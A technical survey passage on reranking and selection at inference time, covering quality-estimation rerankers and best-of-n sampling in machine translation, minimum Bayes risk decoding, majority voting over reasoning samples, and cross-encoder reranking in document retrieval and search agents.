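The tuned reranker reduced major errors from 239 to 141, with about half as many badly chosen words. Perhaps it did better because a candidate had to score well with several scorers that had different weaknesses. The expert score improved significantly, although the simpler human rating barely changed. In English to German, where beam search already scored 95.7 with the experts, the reranker's 96.2 was not a significant gain. It clearly improved the ratings for both small models.

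BLEU would have been a poor measure of quality here. It fell from 23.9 to 20.3 with COMET-QE alone, which agrees with the human evaluation, but it also fell to 22.4 with the tuned reranker, whose translations had far fewer serious errors.

### Up to 1,024 samples from a language model

Large language models can translate without special training, and can produce as many samples as a user will pay for. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much best-of-n improves these models' translations. It tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, at five sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

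Each model translated the WMT24 test texts in seven language pairs. The team drew 1,024 candidates per text at temperature 1.0, with a nucleus threshold of 0.95, and took random subsets to estimate the results with fewer candidates. They used KIWI22, a QE model with only half a billion parameters, to choose the output. To limit metric interference, they evaluated the results with several other metrics and human annotators.

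In the six pairs with plentiful training text, the neural metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates, while BLEU and another measure of textual overlap rose until about 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. Much of the gain came early. In English to Chinese, the 7B model (7 billion parameters) scored 73.6 on the metric XCOMET with one sample, 77.0 with eight and 79.1 with 1,024, so the first seven extra samples brought about 60% of the improvement.

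A small model with several samples could sometimes replace a much larger one. In English to Chinese, the 14B model with eight samples scored 79.1 on XCOMET, compared with 77.3 for a single sample from the 72B model. It also scored higher on two other neural metrics, but lower on BLEU (38.0 compared with 40.6). It needed about 28 gigabytes of memory, while the 72B model needed more than 100. Tan and colleagues estimated that it also used slightly less computation. This was an exception, as larger models generally translated better than smaller models with many samples when both used the same amount of computation.

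For the human evaluation, four bilingual annotators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each one. They judged 50 segments for each model, with one sample and with 1,024. The table shows the scores from Tan and colleagues.

| Model size | Mean, 1 sample | Mean, best of 1,024 | Median, 1 sample | Median, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 62.2 | 46.6 | 62.5 |
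| 7B | 44.7 | 67.4 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 73.5 |
| 32B | 67.1 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| 72B | 69.4 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 78.5 |

Every model improved, and the smaller ones gained most. The 7B model rose from 44.7 to 67.4, close to the 69.4 that a model ten times its size scored with a single sample. Human references scored 73.5, and the best of 1,024 samples from the 72B model scored slightly higher on average.

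The scores Tan and colleagues report only partly support their conclusion that small models with 1,024 samples "consistently" outperform larger models with one. Across the ten possible pairings of a smaller model's best of 1,024 with a larger model's single sample, the smaller model has the higher mean in seven and the higher median in only four. Two of the seven wins in mean score are by less than half a point, which means little with 50 segments. The 3B model also scores slightly higher than the 7B model when each has a single sample, another sign of noise.

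The single-sample baseline was also easy to beat. It was one random draw at temperature 1.0, whereas a user who wanted only one translation would probably choose a lower temperature to avoid unlikely words. Some of the gain may therefore come from discarding samples that a lower temperature would not have produced. Fernandes and colleagues had compared their rerankers with beam search, which is a harder baseline to beat.

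#### The failure in Icelandic

The seventh pair was English to Icelandic, and the models had seen little Icelandic text. As the number of samples grew, the overlap measures fell sharply for every model except the largest, while all the neural metrics went up.

In one example, the single sample was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30 on KIWI22. The best of 256 samples switched into Chinese halfway through and scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80. KIWI22's input contains the source and the candidate but not the requested language, so a fluent Chinese translation can score higher than a poor Icelandic one. Drawing more samples makes the reranker more likely to select such a mistake, which is an example of over-optimisation.

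BLEU revealed this failure because it measures overlap with a reference, which was in Icelandic, even though it is less accurate for ordinary translations. A language identification program could also have removed the Chinese candidates before scoring.

#### Training on the score instead

A QE score can also guide training. Tan and colleagues compared best-of-n with MT-Zero-R1, a method that trains Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning with automatic translation scores as the reward. They trained the MT-Zero-R1 models themselves because its developers had not released any. In English to Chinese, the 7B model scored 78.0 on XCOMET after this training. Without it, the 7B model scored 77.0 with eight samples and 79.1 with 1,024. At 3B, the model without this training beat both trained versions on the neural metrics with eight samples, although one trained version had a higher BLEU score.

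A quality score can be used both to train a translation model and to choose among its outputs. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained with COMET or COMET-QE as the reward against models that reranked 100 candidates. Training often gave the larger improvement, and adding MBR decoding to a trained model made the gains more consistent across metrics. Training takes more compute at the start, but afterwards one output per sentence may be enough.

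#### How many samples a sentence needs

Systems usually draw the same number of candidates for every sentence, which wastes computation on some sentences. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, drew 1,024 candidates for each sentence and measured how the gain grew with the number of candidates. With a small translation model, about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their possible gain within 128 candidates, while the others were still improving.

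The generator's uncertainty about its next token had a correlation of 0.43 with a sentence's total gain from reranking, but no correlation with the number of candidates needed to reach that gain. A system may therefore do better to draw candidates in batches and decide after each batch whether to continue.

Scoring also takes compute, since the best QE models can be as large as the generator. *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking* (2024) reduces this compute by using the scores so far to decide which candidate to score next. This method reached the same QE score with 70 scored candidates as a simpler method did with 180.

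### Reranking in recent WMT systems

Teams at WMT have kept using these methods as the generators changed. In 2023, Deguchi and colleagues entered a system that produced 900 candidates for each sentence. Its nine generators were seven translation models, a combination of all seven, and a version of that combination that also looked up similar examples. Each generator produced 50 candidates by beam search and 50 by nucleus sampling. A reranker of Lee's type picked the best candidate from each group of 50, and MBR decoding with COMET chose among the remaining 18.

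On the previous year's English-to-Japanese test, this raised BLEU from 25.5 to 27.1 and COMET from 86.4 to 88.4. Both scores may be inflated, because one reranker targeted BLEU and the other COMET. But chrF, a character-based measure used by neither reranker, also rose from 34.0 to 35.6. Using the reference to choose the best of the final 18 candidates would have given 30.5 BLEU, so a selection gap remained.

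Tan and Monz's 2025 entry generated 512 candidates with Qwen2.5-72B and used three QE models to choose among them. Because one QE model scores from −25 to 0 and the other two from 0 to 100, Tan and Monz ranked the candidates separately with each model and returned the candidate with the best average rank.

Their system came 4th of 41 in the Japanese-to-Chinese automatic ranking, ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Human judges ranked it between 8th and 13th, below both of those models. The automatic ranking used metrics related to the three used to choose the translations, so metric interference probably explains some of the difference. The organisers did not evaluate the same model with only one sample per input, so the results don't show how much reranking helped.

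*Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared candidates sampled independently with candidates generated sequentially, by repeatedly asking the model to translate again and do better. The same QE model chose the final output for both methods. Sequential candidates gave better results when there were few of them. With 30 candidates, human annotators found the sequential translations more fluent and better in style, but the independent ones more accurate. Both methods used the same number of rounds, but the sequential method used slightly more computation because each round also had to read earlier translations.

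Without a reranker, sequential translation stopped improving after about five rounds and sometimes got worse. The model could produce better translations than its latest one, but finding them required a separate score.

In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), a competition paper, the same researchers questioned whether QE models can still provide that score. They took about 200 texts in each of two language pairs and gathered eight translations of each, mostly from strong systems, that human experts had already scored. Picking at random would find the best translation 12.5% of the time. The QE models found it 14% to 18% of the time in English to Chinese and 11% to 18% in English to Russian.

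Language models did better when asked to compare two translations at a time. Each pair went to the judge twice, in both orders, because judges sometimes favour whichever translation comes first. The candidate with the best win-loss record became the output. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judge the team chose for its competition entry, found the best translation 20% of the time in Chinese and 36% in Russian. Eight candidates require 56 comparisons with this method, but only eight scores with a QE model.

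These translations came from different systems and were mostly good, so they were hard to tell apart. Random samples from a small model contain more obvious errors, which may be why a QE model as small as KIWI22 improved Qwen2.5 so much. The language-model judges had a clear advantage among strong translations, but even there they usually failed to pick the one that the human experts had scored highest.

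## Choosing the candidate that agrees with the others

Most of the rerankers described so far judge each candidate by itself. A system can instead compare the candidates and return the one that agrees best with the rest. In translation this is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, and several WMT systems used it as a last step. For questions with short answers, this is usually done by majority vote.

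### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

In Bayesian decision theory, the risk of a choice is its expected loss, and the best choice is the one with the lowest risk. A translation system can't compute the loss directly because it has no reference translation. MBR decoding therefore treats the generator's own outputs as possible references. Let G(y, y′) measure how similar a candidate y′ is to a reference y, for example by sentence-level BLEU. For a source sentence x, MBR decoding returns

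ŷ = arg max Σ p(y | x) G(y, y′),

where the maximum is over the candidates y′ and the sum runs over every possible output y. That sum has far too many terms to compute, so the system draws n samples y₁, …, yₙ and estimates it by an average:

score(y′) = (1/n) Σ G(yᵢ, y′).

The probability disappears from the second formula because likely outputs turn up more often among the samples.

Suppose there are three candidate translations, A, B and C. A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.3. The average similarity to the other two is 0.7 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.45 for C, so the system returns A. An odd translation gets a low score because it resembles nothing else in the list, even if the generator gave it a high probability.

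If the same n samples serve as both candidates and references, comparing every candidate with every reference takes n² comparisons. But the two sets can differ. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) recommends using references that represent everything the generator might produce and limiting the candidates to its better outputs.

### From BLEU to neural metrics

Researchers in parsing and speech recognition used MBR decoding in the 1990s. *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) applied it to lists of 1,000 Chinese-to-English translations, weighting each one by the translation model's probability, and called the result a "consensus translation". The paper also showed that the usual rule, returning the most probable translation, is MBR decoding with a similarity measure that gives 1 for an identical translation and 0 for any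 other, even one that differs by a single word.

When Kumar and Byrne used BLEU to measure similarity between candidates, the BLEU score of the chosen translations rose from 31.2 to 31.5, a gain no larger than the margin of a 70% confidence interval. Choosing by an error rate that ignores word order lowered that error rate from 41.3% to 40.4%, a clearer improvement. In most cases, a measure brought the largest gain when they also used it to evaluate the output.

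Neural translation gave researchers a stronger reason to use the method. Stahlberg and Byrne had found that a neural model's most probable output is often empty. Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that this is a fault in the decision rule and not necessarily in the model. They sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence. For 46.7% of the English-to-German sentences, all 1,000 were different, so none stood out by frequency. But the translations still shared words and phrases, and an empty one would have almost nothing in common with the rest, even if it appeared as often as any of them.

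Eikema and Aziz then tested MBR decoding with 30 samples, using METEOR, another automatic measure of overlap with a reference. The table gives their METEOR scores.

| Direction | Beam search | One random sample | MBR, 30 samples | Oracle, 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 34.9 | 20.5 | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| German to English | 39.4 | 26.6 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
| English to Nepali | 31.3 | 30.6 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
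| Nepali to English | 17.2 | 12.8 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Sinhala to English | 18.4 | 13.7 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

MBR decoding was much better than a single sample in every case, but it beat beam search only when translating into Nepali and Sinhala. The comparison probably favours MBR decoding, because it used METEOR to choose translations and METEOR was also the evaluation metric.

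*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) replaced word overlap with BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings from a candidate and a reference. The researchers drew 1,000 samples per sentence and had professional translators mark errors in the resulting translations, counting 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. In English to German, beam search averaged 2.03 error points per sentence. MBR decoding with BLEU reduced this to 1.86, and two versions of BLEURT reduced it to 1.57 and 1.66. Only the BLEURT gains were significant. A human translation scored 0.39. The BLEURT translations used less common wording, and their BLEU scores fell from 34.3 to 29.2 and 25.4. In German to English, where beam search averaged only 0.35 points, the gains were small.

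The method depends on a good generator, because if most of the samples are bad, the most typical one is probably bad too. When Freitag and colleagues used a model a quarter of the size, MBR decoding lowered the translators' rating from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6, although the BLEURT score rose slightly.

A thousand samples also required a million BLEURT comparisons per sentence. Using only five randomly chosen samples as references cut this to 5,000 and still gave a large improvement over beam search, at least as measured by BLEURT.

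A quality estimation model would need only 1,000 scores. Freitag and colleagues tried two such models on the same samples, and the translators rated the results 4.05 and 3.44, below beam search (4.47) and MBR decoding (4.67). Some of the chosen translations had nothing to do with the source sentence. Comparison with the other samples would have ruled these out, but quality estimation doesn't include that check, so a bad candidate can be chosen if the model overrates it. Fernandes and colleagues had similar trouble with COMET-QE.

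Newer quality estimation models have narrowed or reversed this difference. *Unveiling the Power of Source* (Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on identical candidates. With 400 beam-search candidates from a strong English-to-German model, quality estimation scored 86.5 on XCOMET and MBR decoding scored 85.7, although MBR decoding needed 160,000 comparisons. With 128 samples from a language model, MBR decoding scored slightly higher in English to German and slightly lower in Chinese to English. These are automatic scores, but XCOMET was not used to choose the translations.

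MBR decoding also takes on the biases of its similarity measure. According to Bertsch and colleagues, earlier studies found that BLEU favours short sentences and that COMET lets through more wrong names and numbers because it is not sensitive enough to these errors.

### Majority vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced a simpler kind of agreement for questions with short answers. The model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. The system samples this many times, discards the reasoning and returns the most frequent answer:

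â = arg max Σ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise. Despite the name "majority vote", the winner needs only more votes than any other answer.

One of their questions asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Google's PaLM model, choosing the most probable token at each step, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different calculations. The vote relies on correct solutions often reaching the same answer in different ways, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers.

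Voting over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% with a single output to 74.4%. UL2, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. With the same number of samples, voting also beat choosing the sample with the highest log-probability. Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples were usually enough to get most of the gain.

Bertsch and colleagues showed that a majority vote is a special case of MBR decoding. Let two outputs have a similarity of 1 if their final answers match and 0 if they don't, whatever their reasoning:

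G(y, y′) = 1 if ans(y) = ans(y′), and 0 otherwise.

The average similarity of a candidate to the n samples is then the share of samples with the same final answer, so the most common answer scores highest and wins the vote. If the whole text had to match, the same rule would favor the most probable output, and the two correct solutions to the bike question would no longer raise each other's scores. Voting also avoids the n² comparisons, because the system only has to count the answers.

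### When the vote wins and when it fails

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of samples, and the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve wrong answers, 5% each. With three samples and ties broken at random, the most common answer is right 48% of the time. With 40 samples, the right answer appears 16 times on average and each wrong answer appears twice, so the most common answer is right more than 99% of the time, even though most samples are wrong.

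On a second question, the right answer appears in 10% of samples, one common wrong answer appears in 30%, and the rest are scattered as before. With 40 samples, the common wrong answer gets 12 votes on average and the right answer gets 4. The vote picks the right answer only about 2% of the time, compared with 10% for a single sample, and drawing more samples lowers its accuracy further.

The right answer is still among the 40 samples 98.5% of the time, so a good verifier could find it. With the imperfect checker from the earlier example, which accepts one in ten wrong answers, the chosen answer would be right about 53% of the time. This falls to 22% if the checker also accepts the tempting wrong answer every time, so a verifier helps most when it rejects the wrong answer that the generator gives most often.

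These cases show why the accuracy of voting levels off. With more samples, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question, so accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right. If half of a test's questions were like the first and half like the second, one sample would score 25%, a vote over 40 samples about 51%, and a vote over thousands 50%. Coverage would already be 99% with 40 samples.

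The number of samples voting needs depends on Δ, the right answer's lead over the most common wrong one. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, while best-of-n needs on the order of 1/Δ if the reranker can recognise the right answer. Ignoring constant factors, a lead of five percentage points means 400 samples for voting and 20 for best-of-n. Voting fails if Δ is zero or negative.

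Questions like the second one are common on hard tests. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two small models for each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger than the losses. Strong agreement did not reliably show whether an answer was right or wrong. Where the samples agreed most, the winning answer was right on 52.5% of the questions for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

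### Weighting the votes

A *weighted vote* adds up the reranker's scores for all samples with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. On the second question, 100 samples would contain about ten right answers and 30 copies of the tempting one. If the reranker scores each right answer 0.9 and each tempting one 0.2, the totals are 9 and 6, and the right answer wins. If the tempting answer scores 0.4 instead, its total rises to 12 and it wins, even though best-of-n would still choose the right answer. The weighted vote is less sensitive than best-of-n to a single overrated sample. One wrong sample with a score of 0.95 would win under best-of-n but adds less than one point to a total in the weighted vote.

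Weighted voting can improve on a plain majority vote only if the weights contain information that the counts lack. Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes by the model's own length-adjusted probability for each output, and accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain vote. The weights were nearly equal because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. When they divided each answer's total weight by its number of votes, which removed the effect of frequency, accuracy fell to 22.1%.

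### How many samples each question needs

As in translation, drawing a fixed number of samples wastes computation on some inputs. Wang, Zhang and Wang measured this waste in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026), testing four models on seven test sets with up to 128 samples per question. They selected answers by vote, with a reward model, or with an oracle. For each of the 84 combinations of model, test set and selection method, they compared the smallest number of samples that gave the best average accuracy with the smallest number that was best for each question.

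In 79 cases, the questions needed fewer samples on average than the shared number, and in 78 of those they needed less than half of it. One sample is enough for questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and it is best for questions where voting lowers accuracy. A smaller group of questions improves steadily with more votes, which raises the shared number for the whole test. The measure may exaggerate the waste, because a tiny gain in average accuracy can raise the shared number a lot. It also uses the correct answers to find each question's best number, which a working system can't do.

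One remedy is to stop sampling once the leading answer is safely ahead. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) simulates two such stopping rules, varying the gap between the two most likely answers, which determines how many samples a vote needs. However, stopping rules have to wait for some samples before requesting more. Wang, Zhang and Wang found that 128 samples drawn in parallel took only two to three times as long as one, so stopping early often saved memory but made the system slower. They instead trained a small network to predict how many samples to draw from the model's internal state after it reads the question. With Qwen3-4B on 500 competition mathematics problems, this used 20% of the memory and 45% of the time, and accuracy fell from 92.9% to 92.1%.

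### When a vote is the right baseline

A vote is usually the better baseline when answers are short and easy to compare and no trusted reranker is available. Asking a small model to judge its own samples is a poor substitute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* compared the two methods on the same eight samples per problem, using school and competition mathematics. Voting beat the model's own choice by 5 to 17 percentage points with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the difference was two points or less, too small to distinguish from chance. When a reliable verifier exists, such as a proof checker, a vote is too weak a baseline because it discards correct answers that the model reaches only rarely.

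A plain vote can't choose between translations, essays or summaries, since hardly any two are identical. MBR decoding with a softer similarity measure can replace it. For programs, a system can run the candidates on the same inputs and count two as similar if their outputs match. For news summaries, Bertsch and colleagues compared 30 candidates with 30 other samples by the words they shared. The overlap with human summaries rose from 44.0 for a single output to 46.9, and the score on a neural metric not used to choose the summaries rose slightly, from 88.0 to 88.4.

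## Retrieving documents, then reranking them

A search engine also chooses among candidates, but its candidates are documents that already exist. Many engines first use a fast program called a *retriever* to pick k documents, often 100 or 1,000, from a collection that may contain millions. A slower model, the *reranker*, then scores those k documents and reorders them. The retriever supplies the candidates, as the generator does in translation.

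### Why the reranker can't score everything

A retriever is fast because it does most of its work before a query arrives. BM25, a long-established formula, scores a document by the query words it contains. An index records which documents contain each word, so the program can skip documents that contain none of the query's words. A *dense retriever* uses a neural network to turn every document into a list of numbers, which it stores. When a query arrives, the network converts only the query, and the program finds the documents whose lists are most similar to the query's.

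The usual reranker is a *cross-encoder*, a neural network that takes the query and one document together as input. It can relate each word of the query to each word of the document, but it can't compute its scores in advance because they depend on the query. According to *ReasonIR* (2025), the time a dense retriever needs to encode a query of L tokens grows with L², whatever the size of the collection. The time a cross-encoder needs to rerank k documents of D tokens each grows with k(L + D)².

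In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) trained an early cross-encoder on 12.8 million pairs of a query and a passage in about 30 hours, or about 120 pairs a second, using a Google device built for neural networks. Scoring a pair takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it, so the same device might score 1,000 passages in three seconds. Scoring ten million passages would take about eight hours for each query.

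The reranker can't return a document that the retriever missed, so the retriever's *recall at k*, the share of the relevant documents that appear in its top k, sets a ceiling for the reranker. The oracle score set a similar ceiling for Och's lists of translations.

Results in *Rerank Before You Reason* (Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, 2026) show this ceiling. On 830 difficult questions, the retriever placed 20.8% of the relevant documents in its top ten. Two language models, each run at two levels of reasoning effort, then reordered those ten documents. Recall at ten stayed at 20.8% because the ten documents were the same. Recall at five rose from 14.9% to as much as 19.7%, close to the 20.8% limit. When the best reranker could choose from 50 documents, its recall at five reached 32.2%.

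### Cascades and Watson

A system can have more than two stages, with each one passing fewer documents to a scorer that needs more computation. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, trace this design, known as a cascade, to work on nested rankers by Matveeva and colleagues in 2006. Wang, Lin and Metzler (2011), in *A Cascade Ranking Model For Efficient Ranked Retrieval*, observed that researchers usually sought accuracy through better scoring functions and speed through faster query processing, which made it hard to optimise both together. In a cascade, the designer addresses both when deciding how many documents each stage should score.

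IBM applied a similar design to answering questions. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes DeepQA, the software behind Watson, IBM's system for the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. For each clue, Watson searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and other sources, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. A filter that needed little compute then reduced these to about 100 by checking, for example, whether a candidate was the right type of thing, such as a city or a president.

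Watson then searched again for each candidate answer, adding it to the query as a required term, and more than 50 scorers assessed the evidence. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", it found the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Scorers that compared wording gave Ford and Nixon almost the same score. Another scorer, which compared grammatical structure, gave Nixon a higher score because he was the one who was pardoned. For a clue about a tax collector in 1594, a scorer that checked dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

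Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A trained model combined the scores and estimated how likely the top answer was to be right. Watson used this estimate to decide whether to answer.

The right answer was among Watson's top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that the system had "no hope" on the rest. By 2010 Watson could attempt 70% of questions and get about 85% of those right, which is about 60% of all questions. Choosing the wrong candidate doesn't explain the whole gap between 60% and 85%, because Watson would also have got some of the skipped questions right. An older IBM question-answering system had answered 13% correctly after four weeks of adaptation.

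Watson took two hours per question on a single processor. Spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores cut this to between three and five seconds. The total computation, two to three and a half core-hours, did not fall, but the system could assess many candidates at once. Best-of-n has the same advantage over methods in which each step must wait for the previous one.

### Reranking with BERT

Nogueira and Cho built their reranker from BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text. BM25 retrieved 1,000 passages for each query. BERT took the query and one passage at a time, up to 512 tokens in total, and a small added layer converted its output into a probability that the passage was relevant. The system then sorted the passages by probability.

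They tested it on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries for which people had marked relevant passages. They measured MRR@10, which scores each query as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten. The average score, multiplied by 100, was 16.5 for BM25, 28.1 for the previous best system and 35.8 for the largest BERT model.

The gain required little new training data because pretraining had supplied most of what the reranker needed. Nogueira and Cho used less than 2% of the available examples, and a model trained on only 100,000 pairs beat the previous best by 1.4 points. But the reranker could only reorder the 1,000 passages BM25 retrieved, and for some queries these didn't include the relevant one, because people had marked passages from the top ten results of Bing, a different search engine.

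### When more documents make the results worse

If a reranker is more accurate than the retriever, giving it a longer list should help until reranking takes too much compute. Jacob and colleagues tested this with lists of up to 5,000 documents, far beyond the usual 100 or 1,000. They combined BM25 and two dense retrievers with cross-encoders and commercial rerankers on eight datasets, five academic and three from business uses such as questions about financial filings and technical manuals. The table gives the share of combinations with each outcome, measured by recall at ten.

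| Outcome | Academic data (60 combinations) | Business data (27 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking beat the retriever for at least one list length | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| It did so and was never worse than the retriever | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| It did so and was best with the longest list | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| It did so but was worse than the retriever with the longest list | 53.3% | 44.4% |

Reranking a short list of documents usually helped, but making the list long enough often removed the whole gain. In the first version of their study, Jacob and colleagues also plotted an oracle that always picked the relevant documents from the list. The oracle did much better than the real rerankers, and the gap grew as the lists got longer.

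The reranker sometimes gave a high rank to documents with no connection to the query in wording or subject, which Jacob and colleagues call *phantom hits*. For a query about how a molecule binds to two related ion channels, the retriever ranked a relevant document first and a trial of exercise for older people 3,646th, but the reranker moved the relevant document to 35th and the exercise trial to third. Jacob and colleagues found these cases by looking at queries where a longer list had lowered recall, so the examples don't show how common the fault is.

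The likely cause is the training data. Developers often train a reranker on documents that a retriever has already found, so it may learn to separate good matches from near misses without seeing many unrelated documents. One pair of models was trained with 16,384 irrelevant documents per batch for the retriever but only four for the reranker. A longer list also gives the reranker more chances to overrate a document, a risk that Jacob and colleagues compare with over-optimisation in best-of-n.

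Two results limit the finding. On the business data, rerankers kept improving BM25's results as the lists grew, although the best dense retriever alone did better than BM25 with reranking. Reranking with GPT-4o mini, a general language model, also kept improving results up to 1,000 documents. GPT-4o mini reranked *listwise*, comparing 20 documents at a time and moving the best ones up from the bottom of the list, whereas the cross-encoders scored each document separately. Jacob and colleagues tried listwise reranking with only one retriever and judged it too slow for practical use.

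Studies from 2026 also report little benefit from lengthening the list, though the lists they tested were much shorter. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), going from 50 to 100 documents roughly doubled the cost and added only eight known relevant query-document pairs, with no clear change in the final ranking. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) reports that gains levelled off or reversed after 30 documents on one test and 40 on another. That system reranks all the documents together, so a long list also gives it a very long input.

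Even with a short list, a reranker can make the results worse if it doesn't suit the documents. In *SciRet* (2026), a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO reduced the share of relevant results in the top five from 60% to 40% on scientific texts. In *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), BM25's ranking of long German documents scored 0.564 on NDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality. Voyage's Rerank 3 lowered this to 0.430 when it received only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, but raised it to 0.663 with 8,192 tokens. Rerankers from Cohere and Perplexity showed the same pattern, probably because the relevant text often came after the first 1,024 tokens.

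NDCG@10 rewards a system for placing relevant documents near the top. In its simplest form it starts from

DCG = Σ rᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where rᵢ is the relevance of the document at rank i and the sum runs over the first ten ranks. Dividing by the highest possible DCG gives a score between 0 and 1, which researchers often multiply by 100. A relevant document counts for 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth.

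### Rerankers that reason

A system can also spend more computation on each document. In *Rank1*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained the first reranker that writes out its reasoning before scoring. They collected more than 600,000 examples in which DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 judged whether a passage answered a query, and trained Qwen2.5 models on the 386,000 they considered most reliable. Rank1 writes a chain of reasoning that ends in "true" or "false". A document's score is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

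On BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning to recognise a relevant document, the retriever's original list scored 26.5 on NDCG@10. Reranking with the three Rank1 models raised the score to between 27.5 and 29.4, while older rerankers trained on the same collection lowered it to between 13.7 and 16.8. The retriever had an advantage, since its queries included reasoning written by GPT-4o that the rerankers did not receive.

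On BEIR, a collection of more ordinary searches, Rank1 scored about 41, compared with 44.7 for one of the older rerankers. Weller and colleagues attribute part of the gap to missing relevance labels. On a smaller test where Rank1 also seemed weak, they labelled the top documents that nobody had judged and rechecked those marked irrelevant. The score of Rank1's 7B model rose from 66.1 to 78.6, while an older 7B reranker's rose only from 76.2 to 76.9. They did not correct BEIR's labels this way. Forcing Rank1 to reason for longer lowered its scores on average.

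None of these comparisons isolated the effect of reasoning, because the older rerankers also had different base models and training examples. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) isolated it by training Qwen2.5 models on Rank1's data, once with the reasoning and once with only the final "true" or "false". At 7B, the model without reasoning scored 31.0 on BRIGHT, compared with 27.8 for the model with reasoning. On searches from MS MARCO, the scores were 62.4 and 57.4. The model without reasoning also scored higher on average at 1.5B and 3B, although reasoning helped on some subjects.

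They then switched off the reasoning in the trained 7B reasoning model by inserting a sentence stating that it had finished thinking. Its BRIGHT score rose from 27.8 to 30.8, but the smallest model's score fell from 15.6 to 11.6.

This may be because the reasoning model gave so few intermediate scores. On one MS MARCO test, it scored almost no passages between 0.1 and 0.9, while the reranker trained without reasoning scored 11.4% of them in that range. Once the reasoning model had written that a passage was relevant, it assigned "true" a probability close to 1, so it couldn't rank a passage that fully answered the query above one that answered it in part. Switching the reasoning off made the model worse at deciding whether a passage was relevant but better at ordering passages. A yes-or-no judge may therefore be less suited to search than to mathematics problems, where any correct answer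 will do.

Jedidi and colleagues also combined several reasoning chains for each passage. This helped somewhat, but the model without reasoning still did better and used far less compute. *ReasonIR* estimates that Rank1-7B can be a few hundred times slower than a dense retriever of similar size.

Later work has tried to shorten the reasoning. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) found that a listwise reranker called Rank-K kept returning to decisions it had already made, without new evidence, and trained it on its own shorter reasoning chains. *Lychee-Reranker* (2026) instead varies how much it compresses each document. Halving the compression for all 100 candidates raised the computation by 89% but the average NDCG@10 only from 58.5 to 58.8. Its developers therefore also tested a cascade that uses one model to score 100 heavily compressed documents and then rescore the best 20 in more detail.

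### Reranking inside search agents

A search agent is a language model that searches repeatedly, using what it finds to decide what to look for next. Its developers can spend more compute on the agent's reasoning or on choosing better documents for it. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin compared the two, using OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b as both agents and listwise rerankers. The agent always received five documents per search, either directly from the retriever or chosen by the reranker from the retriever's top 10, 20 or 50. The table gives their results for the larger model.

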